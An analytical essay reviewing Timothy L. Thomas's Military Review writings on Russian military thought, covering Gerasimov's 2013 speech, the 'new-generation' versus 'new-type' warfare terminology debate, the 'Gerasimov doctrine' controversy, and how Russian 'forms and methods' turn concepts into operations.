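# Timothy L. Thomas's Military Review Essays on Russia's Way of War and Its "Forms and Methods"

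## Thomas, his essays and the five elements of Russian military thought

Timothy L. Thomas is a retired US Army lieutenant colonel who studies what Russian officers write about war. Between 2017 and 2019 he published three essays on the subject in *Military Review*, the US Army's professional journal. They cover military theory, meaning how Russian generals and military academics expect future wars to go and how they get from that expectation to organizations, weapons and plans. The essays often discuss robots, electronic warfare, automated command and information weapons, but they barely mention artificial intelligence. Thomas does not mention it in the 2017 essay, and he mentions it once in the 2019 essay, to note that the Russian forecasters he was discussing had left it out.

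Thomas served in the 82d Airborne Division and headed the department of Soviet military-political affairs at the Army's Russian Institute in Garmisch, Germany, according to the Journal of Information Warfare's author page, *Timothy Thomas*. He then became an analyst at the Foreign Military Studies Office at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, an Army research office that works from open foreign sources. The office published his book *Kremlin Kontrol* (2017), on Russia's "political-military reality". He later moved to MITRE, a non-profit corporation that does research for the US government, where he wrote for the US European Command and the Army's Futures and Concepts Center. So his readers are mostly people who have to plan against Russia, and he tends to end a piece by telling them what to watch.

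### The essays and how Thomas works

In *The Evolving Nature of Russia's Way of War* (July–August 2017), Thomas asks what three much-quoted Russian texts have in common when read in full and side by side. They are a 2013 speech by General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the General Staff; an article from later that year by S. G. Chekinov and S. A. Bogdanov, two officers no longer on active service; and a 2015 speech by Andrey Kartapolov, then head of the General Staff's main operations directorate. Thomas answers with the list of five elements below and an argument about what Russians call their own way of war.

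"Russia's Forms and Methods of Military Operations" (May–June 2018) has a narrower focus. It examines the organizations and weapons Russia uses to turn a concept into an operation, and how it uses them.

*Russian Forecasts of Future War* (2019) is about how Russian theorists forecast war and what they forecast between 2012 and 2018. Thomas sees two inputs to the process, President Vladimir Putin's directions to the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff, and military planners' own analysis of trends. Putin's part "can only be surmised", so Thomas sets it aside and studies what the military publishes. That is sensible for someone using open sources, but it means that the essay covers only one of the two inputs, and perhaps the less powerful one.

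Thomas complains that other Western analysts have not read the originals. The standard example is Gerasimov's 2013 speech, which most of them know from a newspaper version called "The Value of Science Is in the Foresight". Thomas read the academic journal version. Its title refers to trends in the "forms and methods" of employing armed forces, which he argues are the speech's real subject. He adds that nobody seems to have analyzed the accompanying diagrams.

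Thomas overstates both points. A year and a half earlier, Charles Bartles, who also wrote for the Foreign Military Studies Office, had published *Getting Gerasimov Right* in *Military Review* (January–February 2016). Bartles gives the full newspaper title, the second half of which is a call to rethink the forms and methods of combat operations. He also translates two of the diagrams. One shows nonmilitary measures outnumbering military ones by about four to one, and the other compares traditional forms and methods with new ones. So the newspaper text was not as misleading as Thomas suggests, and at least one American had studied the graphics closely.

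The habit behind the complaint is still a good one, because reading long runs of the journals lets Thomas notice when a term drops out of use, which someone relying on press summaries would miss. For part of this he depends on a translator, Harold Orenstein. The notes to the 2019 essay credit Orenstein with translating four of the Russian texts, including a 2018 speech by Gerasimov. In *Russian Military Thought* (August 2019), a twelve-chapter MITRE report, Thomas writes that without Orenstein it "would lack many key details". The English wording therefore depends on choices made in translation. For example, the 2017 essay gives Gerasimov's title as "Principal Trends" in a caption and "Basic Tendencies" in the text.

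Thomas also warns against mirror-imaging, or assuming that an opponent thinks in one's own categories. His examples in the 2019 report are hybrid warfare, the grey zone (pressure that stays short of open war) and anti-access/area denial (keeping an enemy's forces out of a region). Russian officers either do not use these concepts or understand them differently. Bartles likewise found that Russian officers discussed hybrid warfare only as a Western term or practice. Thomas says that transferring Western concepts "doesn't always work", and that analysts who do it overlook ideas with no Western label, such as the deliberate disorganization of an enemy's command system.

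### Where Russian officers argue about war

The General Staff is the central planning body of the Russian military. Bartles explains that it has a much larger role than the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, though Americans often treat the two as equivalent. Its chief does long-term planning that in the United States falls to the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the combatant commands. He also oversees strategic transport, the development of doctrine, and procurement for every branch of the Ministry of Defense. He does not have operational control of the force, but in peacetime he runs military intelligence and the airborne troops day to day.

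Thinking about future war is part of the General Staff's job. Bartles quotes a Russian definition of military foresight that rests on "knowledge of the objective laws of war". The premise is that war has regularities that officers can study and project forward. Russians call this study military science. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War* defines it similarly, as a system of knowledge about the laws and nature of war, military strategy and ways to prevent war. Russian officers learn to treat forecasting as a discipline with its own literature, whereas a Western officer might regard it as staff work or guesswork.

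Much of that literature comes out of the Academy of Military Science, a non-governmental association, registered in 1994, of researchers from the armed forces, the security services, the defense industry and civilian life. General of the Army Makhmut Gareyev, a theorist Thomas often cites, was its president until his death in 2019. Gerasimov addressed the academy every year from 2013 to 2019, and its journal, *Vestnik Akademii Voennykh Nauk*, prints such speeches with their diagrams. He used the speeches partly to assign work to the members. In 2013, for example, he asked them to help develop new forms and methods for asymmetric action, meaning ways to offset a stronger opponent by striking at weak points.

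The other main outlet is *Military Thought* (*Voennaya Mysl'*), a Ministry of Defense monthly that dates from 1918 and had a circulation of about 1,600 in 2018. Bartles calls it "rather dry" and suspects that Gerasimov chose the newspaper *Voyenno-Promyshlennyy Kurier* for his 2013 article to reach more people, possibly including politicians. The security services compete with the Ministry of Defense for money, and an article showing that the army understood the new threats might have helped the ministry.

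Bartles compares publishing in these journals to peer review, since officers propose an idea in print and others answer it. On that account, a single article is a contribution to a debate and not a guide to policy. Thomas goes further and treats his three texts of 2013 and 2015 as representative of thinking "at the highest levels", because their authors are prominent. This is reasonable for Gerasimov and Kartapolov, who held two of the most important posts on the General Staff. It is less convincing for Chekinov and Bogdanov, a reserve colonel and a retired general. In *Russia's New Way of War 2020* (2021), Thomas counts thirteen articles they wrote in *Military Thought* between 2010 and 2017, but he also credits them with a major effect on how Western analysts understood Russia, so some of their prominence seems to be in the West.

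### The five elements

In the 2017 essay Thomas proposes that Russian military thought has five basic elements, and he labels the list as his own opinion.

The first element is trends in war's changing character, which are shifts already visible in how wars begin, who takes part and what they fight with. One such trend, which Gerasimov observed in 2013, is that states no longer declare their wars.

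Forecasting is the organized study of how future wars will look and what they will require. Thomas takes his definition from *Forecasting in Military Affairs*, a 1975 Soviet book by Yu. V. Chuyev and Yu. B. Mikhaylov. The definition covers the political situation, the pattern of future war, the numbers and quality of both sides' weapons, the war economy, and the enemy's plans. V. V. Kruglov, a reserve major general, wrote in 2016 that forecasters should estimate threats to the country 30 to 50 years out and redo their assessments every three to six months.

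The next element combines strategy with the correlation of forces along strategic axes. Gerasimov has defined strategy as knowledge and action for "preventing, preparing for, and conducting war". A strategic axis is a broad geographical direction along which large forces would attack or defend. The correlation of forces is a comparison of the two sides' strength, which planners use to decide where and how to act. *Russia's Conduct of War* (January 2021) describes how Russia has applied these ideas by placing groupings drawn from several services in military districts astride such axes, where it can reinforce them with reserves, air assault troops and cruise-missile carriers. Bartles writes that models and formulas for the correlation of forces are essential at the tactical level, but that the Russians need a different approach at higher levels, since Gerasimov insists that every war has its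 own logic.

Thomas explained in 2017 that forms are military organizations, and methods are weapons and the military art of using them. Military art is the Russian term for the theory and practice of preparing and conducting military action. Forms and methods are the element Gerasimov was talking about in 2013, when he told the Academy that Russia needed them for its aerospace forces and for operations beyond its borders.

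The last element is the use of past lessons, the systematic study of earlier wars for what they imply about the next one. The German attack of 1941 has had the most lasting influence. It caught the Soviet Union unready, and Thomas thinks it is the most likely reason Russian theorists still give so much attention to the initial period of war, the opening phase, which they expect to decide a great deal. More recent lessons come from Chechnya, Ukraine and Syria, and from watching the Americans in Afghanistan and Iraq.

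The 2019 essay shows how most of these elements connect. Planners use the president's guidance and current trends, including scientific discoveries, to forecast how a war might unfold, and they adjust these forecasts to the geopolitical situation. They then choose forms and methods to suit the forecast and work out what correlation of forces they would need to win. A new weapon can therefore be one of the trends that shape the forecast and later one of the methods planners choose.

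There is decent evidence that the five elements reflect how Russian officers think, rather than a tidy scheme imposed by an American. Summing up the tasks of military science in 2019, Gerasimov named research into the possible nature of conflicts, a system of forms and methods, and trends in the development of weapons, which are three of the five elements. The elements also have Soviet roots. Thomas's MITRE report of that year draws on a 1980 history by I. A. Korotkov, for whom the goal of military thought was to uncover the nature of future struggle. It is harder to say how distinctive the elements are, because every serious staff follows trends and studies old wars, and Thomas opens the 2019 essay by saying that strategists worldwide do so. The vocabulary and the amount of institutional effort that goes into keeping the sequence in order look particularly Russian.

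Thomas kept revising his list of elements after 2017. He had already written about how Russian officers reason in *Thinking Like a Russian Officer*, a 2016 monograph for the Foreign Military Studies Office. MITRE's summary of *Russian Military Thought* gives the sequence as technological trends, forecasting, strategies along the proper axes, forms and methods, and the correlation of forces. The correlation of forces, previously grouped with strategy, now comes last, next to "operational design". Past lessons are no longer in the sequence and instead appear under preparation, in a second, looser group that also includes deception, deterrence and "alternate realities". The arrangement had changed again by the 2021 report, which has separate parts on forecasting, military art and the initial period of war, but none on the correlation of forces or past lessons. Artificial intelligence has a heading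 in that report, but it shares one short part, out of thirteen, with quantum technology.

Thomas's most consequential revision is probably also the smallest in wording, from "trends in war's changing character" to "technological trends". In 2013 Gerasimov's trends had included undeclared wars and popular uprisings, which are not technologies. Thomas seems to have narrowed the phrase because he believes, as he states in the 2019 report, that technology used to influence tactics and now influences strategy as well. Yet the same report quotes a Soviet view that politics has the "deciding role" in the choice of means and methods, and that technology has a logic politicians must understand before they direct it. On that view, a new weapon does not settle how Russia will fight, because someone still has to decide what it is for.

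## Three Russian texts and the case for "new-type warfare"

In the 2017 essay, Thomas looks for his five elements in three Russian texts and finds many of them in each. He puts as much effort into examining the several terms Russian officers have used for contemporary war. He thinks American analysts have given too much attention to one that the Russians have dropped.

### Gerasimov's speech of early 2013

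Gerasimov begins with trends such as undeclared wars and "color revolutions", mass protests that can break out quickly and help bring down governments. He says nonmilitary methods sometimes work better than military ones. Some states, he says, steer a conflict by combining a population's "protest potential" with covert military measures, information operations and special forces, and may then send in troops openly as peacekeepers. Thomas notes the irony that Russia later annexed Crimea in a similar way.

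The rest of the speech is more conventional. Gerasimov expects noncontact warfare, fought at a distance with precision weapons and information means, to become the main tactic because information technology has reduced the distance and time between opponents. In his account, pauses between operations disappear and the differences between strategy, operations and tactics shrink. He also wants a territorial defense that joins civilian and military bodies, and he says Russia must "outrun" its adversaries rather than copy them.

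Western readers mostly remember the 4:1 ratio of nonmilitary to military measures. It comes from a chart, translated by Bartles, in which Gerasimov follows a conflict through six stages, from "covert origin" through crisis to the return of peace. The nonmilitary measures include sanctions, economic blockade and the formation of a political opposition, and the military ones include deployment and peacekeeping. Gerasimov calls the ratio a "correlation", though it is not the correlation of forces. He gives no unit, so it could refer to the number of measures, the effort behind them or their importance.

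### Chekinov and Bogdanov on new-generation warfare

Chekinov and Bogdanov's article appeared in *Military Thought* later in 2013. They use "new-generation warfare" to mean future war that a side wins through information superiority and early action. Information superiority is partly technical and includes better reconnaissance, communications and control. It is also psychological, in that a state pressures another society through the media, nongovernmental organizations, foreign grants, religious groups and disinformation.

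The English version of the article uses "anticipatory operations" for early action. Thomas says the Russian is closer to "the first to see will be the first to start decisive actions", and he treats the idea as a kind of forecasting. This seems a stretch, because forecasting is long-range study and the phrase suggests good reconnaissance followed by a first strike. Still, one of his five elements is based on this reading.

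The two officers divide the war into an opening and a closing period. The attacker opens with information, electronic warfare and aerospace operations, backed by precision weapons and long-range artillery. These target government and military control centers, key defense plants and the system for managing the enemy's forces, and aim to stop those forces from deploying in good order. Ground troops come in mainly during the closing period, to destroy the remaining units. In a 2015 article, which Thomas summarizes in his essay on forecasts, the pair estimated that the opening period against a competent enemy would last at least a month and wanted the closing period to be as short as possible. They wrote in 2013 that an attacker can be sure of victory once the opponent's political and economic system is ungovernable, its people are demoralized and its key military industries are destroyed or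 beyond repair.

Much of this comes from a Russian view of the 1991 Gulf War. In *The Chekinov-Bogdanov Commentaries of 2010-2017*, a MITRE paper, Thomas (2020) lists the lessons Chekinov and Bogdanov took from the war, including that technology had cancelled out an advantage in numbers and that the "first war of a new age" had begun with an electronic operation alongside air and cruise-missile attacks. They also drew on General Vladimir Slipchenko, who had written in the 1990s about "sixth-generation" war, in which the main aim is to destroy the enemy's economy.

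Chekinov and Bogdanov write a good deal about "aggressors" and "attackers" and warn defenders to expect enemy robots. So the article is partly about what the United States might do to a country like Russia. Thomas finds both this threat and a plan for Russian forces in the article, but it is hard to tell the two apart.

### Kartapolov's speech of early 2015

Kartapolov spoke about new-type warfare roughly a year after Russia took Crimea. This warfare combines military and nonmilitary, direct and indirect action, and for most of the speech he attributed it to the West. He said the United States uses covert activities and "third forces" to stir up trouble inside a country, accuses its government of tyranny or of developing weapons of mass destruction, and then intervenes on the pretext of preventing a humanitarian catastrophe.

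He puts the mixture at 80–90 percent propaganda and 10–20 percent violence. An 80/20 split would match Gerasimov's 4:1 ratio, but the two officers are measuring different things, because Gerasimov's nonmilitary measures include sanctions and diplomacy.

Kartapolov also says that Russia's armed forces are developing "nonstandard forms and methods" to offset the enemy's technological superiority, and that the features of new-type warfare "are being fully used" for this purpose. Thomas calls the speech contradictory and takes these remarks as a clear statement that Russia is preparing to fight the kind of war Kartapolov has condemned. Thomas is probably right, although the sentence, as translated, could also have come from an officer who had studied an opponent's method in order to counter it.

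Kartapolov's speech came with a diagram showing, phase by phase, how a new-type conflict develops and how a state handles it. Thomas wrongly says that no other Russian officer had attempted this, since Gerasimov's 4:1 chart has six numbered stages. More usefully, he observes that Kartapolov's diagram equates indirect actions, the usual Russian term, with hybrid ones, the American term.

### Testing the argument about names

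Thomas argues that the Russian General Staff prefers the term "new-type". Gerasimov used it in 2013 and never said "new-generation" in five annual speeches to the Academy of Military Science, and Kartapolov centered a speech on new-type war. Thomas also says that "new-generation" disappeared from Russian military journals after 2013, and that Chekinov and Bogdanov themselves switched to "new-type". He adds that Russians do not call their own warfare hybrid. A 2015 article in a Russian military journal said the word did not quite fit the country's military glossary, and Putin told *Le Figaro* in May 2017 that the West had imagined hybrid wars. Thomas concludes that American military centers are concentrating on a discarded concept. He values their work and wants it to continue, but he wants new-type warfare to get equal attention.

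| Term | Who used it | What it covers | Whose warfare it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New-generation warfare | Chekinov and Bogdanov, 2012–2013 | Information superiority, then air and missile attack, with ground troops last | A future attacker's, with the United States in 1991 as the main model |
| New-type warfare | Gerasimov, 2013; Kartapolov, 2015; Chekinov and Bogdanov, 2015 and 2017 | Military and nonmilitary, direct and indirect action | Mostly the West's, though Kartapolov adds Russia |
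| Hybrid warfare | Western analysts and, after 2014, many Russian ones | Subversion, information campaigns and irregular forces, sometimes with regular troops | Usually the other side's |

The evidence for the General Staff's preference comes mainly from two speakers. V. A. Kiselev, a professor at Russia's Combined Arms Academy, adds a little support. He wrote in 2017 that officers still had to elaborate the theory of new-type war, so the term was in use but the theory was unfinished.

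The term does not stand out in the wider literature. Revaitis (2018), in *Contemporary Warfare Discourse in Russia's Military Thought*, read 127 Russian texts from August 2008 to December 2017. He found that the dominant terms before the war in Ukraine began in 2014 included asymmetrical warfare, controlled chaos and network-centric warfare, which links sensors, commanders and weapons in one system. Network-centric warfare and controlled chaos stayed prominent after 2014, and information warfare, radio-electronic warfare and hybrid aggression joined them. He does not list "new-generation" or "new-type" warfare among the dominant terms for either period. Thomas may still be right about the General Staff, but someone who read only his essay would overestimate how much Russian officers in general used the phrase.

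In his 2020 paper, Thomas still says that the term "new-generation" disappeared, and that Chekinov and Bogdanov had "completely abandoned" the concept by 2017. But he also reports that they had already used the term in November 2012, in an article on the initial period of war, so the 2013 article was not quite the "one off" he had called it. They also kept their ideas after dropping the term. In 2015 they again expected war to open with electronic warfare and an aerospace operation, and Thomas notes that their passage on weapons that cause earthquakes and typhoons repeats the 2013 article almost word for word.

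When Chekinov and Bogdanov changed the term from "new-generation" to "new-type" war, they seem to have changed its subject too. They use "new-type" twelve times in their 2017 article, in a discussion of cold war. They write that the West began new-type war after the Second World War, using political pressure, information sabotage, secret services and cunning diplomacy, and that it looks so peaceful that people do not recognize it as war. Thomas wrote in 2020 that new-generation warfare focused on weapons, while new-type warfare covered military, nonmilitary and other kinds of fighting.

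Thomas's larger claim is that Russia's military conducts new-type war. If Chekinov and Bogdanov are describing something the West does, their writing is weak evidence for that claim. Thomas admits in 2017 that he has no specific article to make the point, so he relies heavily on Kartapolov's remarks about Russia.

The claim about "hybrid" needs the most qualification. In his 2019 essay Thomas quotes Chekinov and Bogdanov's 2015 reference to "the new-type of warfare (a hybrid war)" and does not comment on the parenthesis. Revaitis found that "hybrid" became popular in Russian military writing after 2014, and he cites a 2016 article by Gerasimov with the word in its title. That article is about an enemy's hybrid methods, which is how Russian writers mostly use the term. But Revaitis also found Russian authors who thought regular armed forces should be able to carry out hybrid operations, though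 he found no open efforts to work out how Russia might use hybrid conflict abroad. He also quotes a Russian analyst, Alexander Khramchikhin, whose line "The West (Russia) is waging a hybrid war against Russia (the West)" made fun of the propaganda on both sides.

### How American analysts used the discarded term

Thomas does not name the American work he has in mind, but the *Unclassified Summary of the TRADOC Russian New Generation Warfare (RNGW) Study*, which Jones, Waddell and colleagues wrote for the US Army's Training and Doctrine Command (TRADOC), fits his description. They define new-generation warfare as Russia's integration of diplomatic, informational, military and economic power to achieve its objectives. Their main finding is that the US Army's ability "to close with and destroy the enemy is at risk".

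They cite Chekinov and Bogdanov for part of the definition. Much of their evidence, however, comes from recent fighting and does not depend on the study's title. Their teams visited Ukraine and the Baltic states, conducted more than 90 interviews and reviewed over 700 reports. They describe Russian forces that could mass artillery and rocket fire at ranges above 100 kilometers, find targets with cheap drones and use air defenses to isolate a battlefield.

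Jones and colleagues also knew the name was a problem. They explain in a footnote that "new-generation warfare" is uncommon in Russian military discourse, that they use it as Western shorthand, and that the Russian military "as of 2016" seemed more focused on new-type war. The summary is undated, but this wording suggests they had noticed the shift before Thomas's essay came out. His objection still has some force, because the main text describes what Russia does "under the concept of" new-generation warfare, and an officer reading quickly could easily miss the footnote and conclude that Russia had a doctrine of that name.

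The "new-generation" label also appeared in the Army's 61-page *Russian New Generation Warfare Handbook*, which its Asymmetric Warfare Group released in 2017, according to The National Interest's *This Is How the Army Thinks Russia Would Wage War*. Like the earlier study, the handbook drew on observation of Russian tactics in Ukraine. TRADOC, which sponsored that earlier study, later used neither "new-generation" nor "new-type" in the title of *How Russia Fights in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2025).

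### What became of the 4:1 ratio

In a 2018 speech to the Academy of Military Science, Gerasimov outlined a probable future war and, according to Thomas's 2019 essay, made "scant mention" of nonmilitary issues. He talked about precision weapons, robots, and strikes on economic targets and systems of state control, and used the phrase "comprehensive destruction" three times. In a November 2017 speech to the Defense Ministry's leadership, he had focused mainly on nuclear and nonnuclear forces, including Kalibr and Iskander missiles.

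Gerasimov's speeches may differ partly because their topics did. The 2018 speech was about how armed struggle should shape the development of the armed forces, so he had less reason to discuss sanctions or protest movements. The topic of the 2013 speech invited him to discuss them, so the ratio is weak evidence for how Russia divides its effort. Revaitis reports that later Russian writing describes future wars as two-thirds hybrid and one-third classical, a ratio of 2:1, with the classical part in the middle. Because the figures vary this much, they look more like ways of stressing a point than measurements.

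Bartles goes further and concludes from the chart that the West sees nonmilitary measures as ways of avoiding war, while Russia considers them to be war. Russian officers had not settled that question. Some Russians do write that such measures are war, and Chekinov and Bogdanov's version of new-type war comes close. But in 2017 they said that the main content of war was still armed force and violence, even though nonmilitary measures had become much more important.

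### The "Gerasimov doctrine" and the limits of three texts

Many people in the West took Gerasimov's speech for a plan. Mark Galeotti, a specialist on Russian security, popularized the phrase "Gerasimov doctrine" after using it on his blog in 2014. *Russia's armed forces under Gerasimov, the man without a doctrine*, by Michael Kofman in Riddle, describes the mistaken belief that followed, that Gerasimov had set out a blueprint in February 2013 for Russian actions in Ukraine and for war with the West. Galeotti had not meant the phrase literally, and he apologized for it in *Foreign Policy* in 2018. He also objected to it in an academic article that year, quoted in the blog post *There is no 'new way of war'* (2018), because the phrase suggested "a concrete plan" and a disciplined state machine able to carry it out, whereas he saw Russia as an "adhocracy".

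Others had made the same point before him. The Carnegie Endowment (2017), a Washington think tank, called the label misleading and described Gerasimov's article as a call to study how warfare was developing. Bartles had argued in 2016 that Gerasimov was only explaining his view of the operational environment. The article came out about a year before the Ukrainian protests that led to the annexation, and Gerasimov could not have foreseen them. In Bartles's account, Gerasimov was describing what many Russians believe the United States does: build up a political opposition through the media and nongovernmental organizations, add special forces and private contractors as order breaks down, and finally install a friendly government. The argument continued after the apology, and Fridman (2019) was still writing about the phrase the following year in *On the "Gerasimov Doctrine"*.

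Bartles's reading is right about the text, but an officer who describes an enemy's method can also borrow it. Bartles expected Russia to answer indirect threats with indirect means of its own, including undeclared troops, private military companies, Cossacks and biker gangs. Thomas sees much the same shift in Kartapolov's speech.

Thomas would probably agree that there is no Gerasimov doctrine. He presents the 2013 speech as a set of trends and research tasks, and he points out that Gerasimov ended by asking the Academy to study approaches to different types of conflict. His 2020 paper also quotes Chekinov and Bogdanov, who explain that proposals from research on strategy become doctrine, with the force of law, once the country's top military and political leaders approve them. By that standard, none of the three texts is doctrine on its own.

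Thomas would still defend the three texts as representative because of who wrote them and how much they have in common. But he also notices that several of the trends in Chekinov and Bogdanov's article seem to come "almost word for word" from Gerasimov's speech. If so, the agreement between the two texts reflects Gerasimov's influence and is little evidence that other officers had reached the same view independently.

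Revaitis's wider sample is a better guide to what Russian officers in general were discussing, although he could access only 127 of the 181 publications he found, and he judged which terms dominate by interpretation rather than by counting them. The three texts are more useful for understanding what the General Staff's leaders wanted others to work on.

Reading more Russian military writing may not settle what Russians think of their own methods. Revaitis found that Russian military writers did not publicly discuss what Russia had done in Crimea and presented the war in eastern Ukraine as a hybrid conflict started by the West. Thomas addresses this problem by comparing their accusations against the West with Russia's own behavior. He writes, for example, that Kartapolov's list of Western methods sounds exactly like the seizure of Crimea. The comparison is persuasive, but it depends on already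 knowing what Russia did there.

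## Forms and methods: how an idea becomes a military operation

Russian officers use the same terms, "forms" and "methods", when working out how to fight contemporary war, though they disagree about what to call it. Thomas's 2018 *Military Review* essay on the two terms is subtitled "The Implementers of Concepts". The definitions and examples below come from his other texts of 2017 to 2021. In most of them Thomas keeps his 2017 definition of forms as organizations and methods as weapons plus military art. On this account, a concept such as asymmetric action remains only an idea until someone chooses the forces for it and decides how they will use their weapons.

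Gerasimov has been asking for new forms and methods for years. Thomas (2019), in *General Staff Chief Valery Gerasimov*, reviews Gerasimov's seven speeches to the Academy of Military Science and counts eleven references to the need for new forms and methods in the 2013 speech. In Thomas's summaries, Gerasimov returns to the subject in every later speech except the 2015 one, which was about lessons from the Second World War.

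| Year | What Gerasimov wanted developed |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Forms and methods for asymmetric operations, aerospace defense, action outside Russia's borders and support of the forces |
| 2014 | Forms for employing groupings of forces, methods for their operations, and the best composition for them |
| 2016 | Forms of strategic operations, and forms and methods for territorial defense |
| 2017 | Forms and methods of troop operations, especially for groupings in distant theaters |
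| 2018 | Forms of employing the armed forces, and methods of conducting operations and combat |
| 2019 | Methods for using future weapons, and forms for countering operations in and from space |

Other analysts noticed the requests too. McDermott (2019) titled his article on the latest one *Gerasimov Appeals for Military Science to Forge New Forms of Combat*. Thomas suspects that Gerasimov kept returning to robots and new weapons because the theorists had not absorbed the point. That could also explain the repeated requests for forms and methods. But Gerasimov believes that every war has its own logic, which would mean that no set of forms and methods could ever be final.

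### From forecast to operation

Thomas's 2019 essay presents his own reconstruction of the sequence, which runs from guidance and trends to a forecast, and then to forms, methods and the correlation of forces. He introduces it cautiously, writing that the process "appears dependent on two inputs". Some links in the sequence have much better support than others.

Thomas set presidential guidance aside in that essay, but his paper on Gerasimov, from later the same year, shows that some of it is public. In May 2012 Putin signed a decree that called for as much as 70 percent of the armed forces' equipment to be modern by 2020. It listed priorities, starting with nuclear deterrent forces and including drones and "robotized strike systems". It also planned a new system of analysis and strategic planning, looking 30 to 50 years ahead, to guide state arms programs. Gerasimov reported on his progress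 in *Military Thought* in December 2017 and put the modern share at 74 percent for the strategic nuclear forces. Thomas calls the article a report card and thinks Gerasimov did quite well, although the 70 percent target was for the armed forces as a whole. The decree's priorities, as Thomas lists them, are mostly about what to buy, so the General Staff still has to work out how to fight with it.

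Forecasting is less orderly than the sequence suggests. Kruglov wrote in 2016 that it is hard to build a "matrix" of armed struggle for forecasters because the weapons, the theater, and the forms and methods of employing formations change so often. Forms and methods are therefore inputs to the forecast as well as results of it. A year later, Kruglov and V. I. Yakupov added that uneven advances in knowledge make it difficult to foresee which countries will make which discoveries. They also found covert nonmilitary action extremely hard to "analyze, consider, and formalize".

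Thomas sometimes makes the process sound more regular than his evidence supports. In his August 2019 report, he writes that Russian leaders "now" make new forecasts every four to six months. Kruglov recommended a similar interval, three to six months, but Thomas presents it as something Russian leaders already do.

Gerasimov's own words give good support for the link between forecasts and forces. In the English translation of his 2013 article that HuffPost published, he asks what modern war is, what the army should prepare for and how it should be armed. He says that only the answers can determine how the armed forces should develop over the long term. In 2018 he told the Academy that the type of armed forces Russia needs depends on the quality of its forecasts.

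It is less certain where the correlation of forces belongs in the sequence. Thomas puts it last, saying planners calculate it after considering forms and methods. In 2014 Gerasimov said the main task of the General Staff's research was to recommend what the armed forces should consist of and which correlation of forces would serve them best. He then named forecasting, followed by forms and methods. This does not refute Thomas, since a list of tasks need not follow the order of the work, but it suggests that Thomas took the elements from Gerasimov and partly supplied the order himself.

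The work eventually feeds into Russia's Defense Plan, which is openly discussed and covers the place, time, directions, forces and resources for moving the country to a wartime footing. Forty-nine state bodies worked on the 2016–2020 version. Gareyev, the Academy's president, said in 2017 that operations had become so fast that commanders would have to carry out scenarios and models drawn up beforehand. In the same interview he called a "stereotyped and schematic approach" the greatest enemy of the art of war. A commander would therefore need to have a scenario ready but be willing to abandon it, and Thomas does not discuss how Russian officers are supposed to do both.

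New weapons can start the process again. In *Russian Military Art and Advanced Weaponry*, Thomas (2020) writes that the capabilities of new weapons and the concepts for exploiting them are quickly changing military art. Combat experience can do the same, and Syria is the clearest case. Gerasimov wrote in December 2017 that the campaign had led to new forms of employing the armed forces and new methods of conducting operations. His main example was a set of reconnaissance-strike and reconnaissance-fire loops, which pass targets from drones and other sensors to weapons. The Russians assigned weapons to zones by distance. Aircraft such as the Su-24M bomber covered the nearer zones, the second of which reached 500 kilometers, while cruise missiles and long-range bombers covered a zone with a radius of 4,000 kilometers.

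The General Staff then spread what it had learned through conferences on the campaign and a series of manuals, and rehearsing the loops became mandatory in training. By 2019 Gerasimov was describing a "strategy of limited actions" for defending Russian interests abroad, based on a self-sufficient and highly mobile grouping like the one in Syria. He described every step of this process publicly, though he had an obvious interest in presenting the campaign as a success. The process began with fighting rather than a forecast, so Thomas's sequence seems to be a cycle that planners can enter at more than one point.

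### Territorial defense, from request to exercise

Thomas's 2017 essay has another example in its summary of Gerasimov's 2013 speech. Gerasimov wanted to integrate civilian and military infrastructure so that everyone would fight for Russia's territory if war came. The army needed the cooperation of other state bodies to do this, and Gerasimov concluded that Russia would need new ways to support decision-making.

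Russia soon set up the National Defense Management Center in Moscow, which Thomas also calls by several other English names. At the end of 2014 Gerasimov called its creation the top event of the year and said it allowed the Defense Ministry to monitor situations in real time. Early in 2015 he told the Academy that the Center would forecast how a situation might develop, give leaders information for their decisions and coordinate the federal executive authorities.

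These functions match what territorial defense needed, but in 2015 Gerasimov mainly explained the Center as a response to the Second World War, when the Soviet state had taken too long to change from peacetime to wartime structures. He wanted a uniform command system in place before an attack. The Center could serve both purposes, but Thomas is inferring that it came out of Gerasimov's 2013 request.

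In 2016, more than a year after praising the new Center, Gerasimov again asked researchers for forms and methods of territorial defense. That September the armed forces held Kavkaz-2016, a very large exercise in the Southern Military District. Gerasimov told the army newspaper *Red Star* that one of its tasks was territorial defense, and that the aim was to unite the national economy in a single mission with personnel from the defense, interior and emergencies ministries, the Federal Security Service and the National Guard. The exercise also mobilized defense industry and many administrative offices in the region. This is good evidence that Russia practiced territorial defense in 2016.

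The evidence that the Center ran this part of the exercise is weaker. Thomas wrote in 2017 that the Center "appears" to have taken charge of integrating the military and civilian structures during Kavkaz-2016. He added that it had "reportedly" introduced modeling and simulation to improve decisions, and had started teaching civilians how to work with the military. The claim about teaching fits Gerasimov's 2015 statement that the General Staff Academy had set up a special course for the leaders of state bodies. But Thomas does not mention the Center in his later account of the *Red Star* article.

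The 2017 essay concludes that the objective "seems to have been accomplished", but Gerasimov apparently did not think so. In 2018 he spoke of decisions to create territorial forces, state mobilization reserves and an organization to prepare government bodies for wartime. In 2019 he listed a territorial defense system among the things Russia still needed to create, this time mainly to stop sabotage and other attempts to destabilize the country from within. Thomas reported this in January 2021 without returning to his earlier conclusion, and noted that Russian military publications were only then beginning to discuss territorial defense. Russia seems to have had a coordinating body and some practice by 2016, but not a finished system.

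### What Russian officers mean by a form

Thomas's judgment that Russia had met the objective depends partly on how he defines a form. If a form is an organization, building the Center largely provided the new form Gerasimov had asked for. However, the Russian texts Thomas cites mostly use the word differently.

G. A. Naletov wrote in the Academy's journal in 2012 that the forms of military operations had changed little outwardly, but that their content had changed because officers had new weapons and new ways of using them. He listed the forms as war, armed conflict, operations, strikes, engagements, battles and combat operations, none of which is an organization. P. A. Doulnev and V. I. Orlyansky wrote in the same journal in 2015 that they expected "new forms of military operations in near space", such as operations to defeat an enemy's satellites. Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote that year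 that the strategic operation was the main form for carrying out strategic tasks.

Senior officers use the word in much the same way. In 2015 Kartapolov illustrated the "classical forms" of armed warfare with the covers of Russian military regulations. In 2017 Gerasimov said that the United States had shown new forms of war in Libya, naming a no-fly zone, a naval blockade and the use of private military companies. The title of his 2013 speech refers to forms and methods "of employing armed forces", which suggests that a form is a way of using forces rather than the forces themselves.

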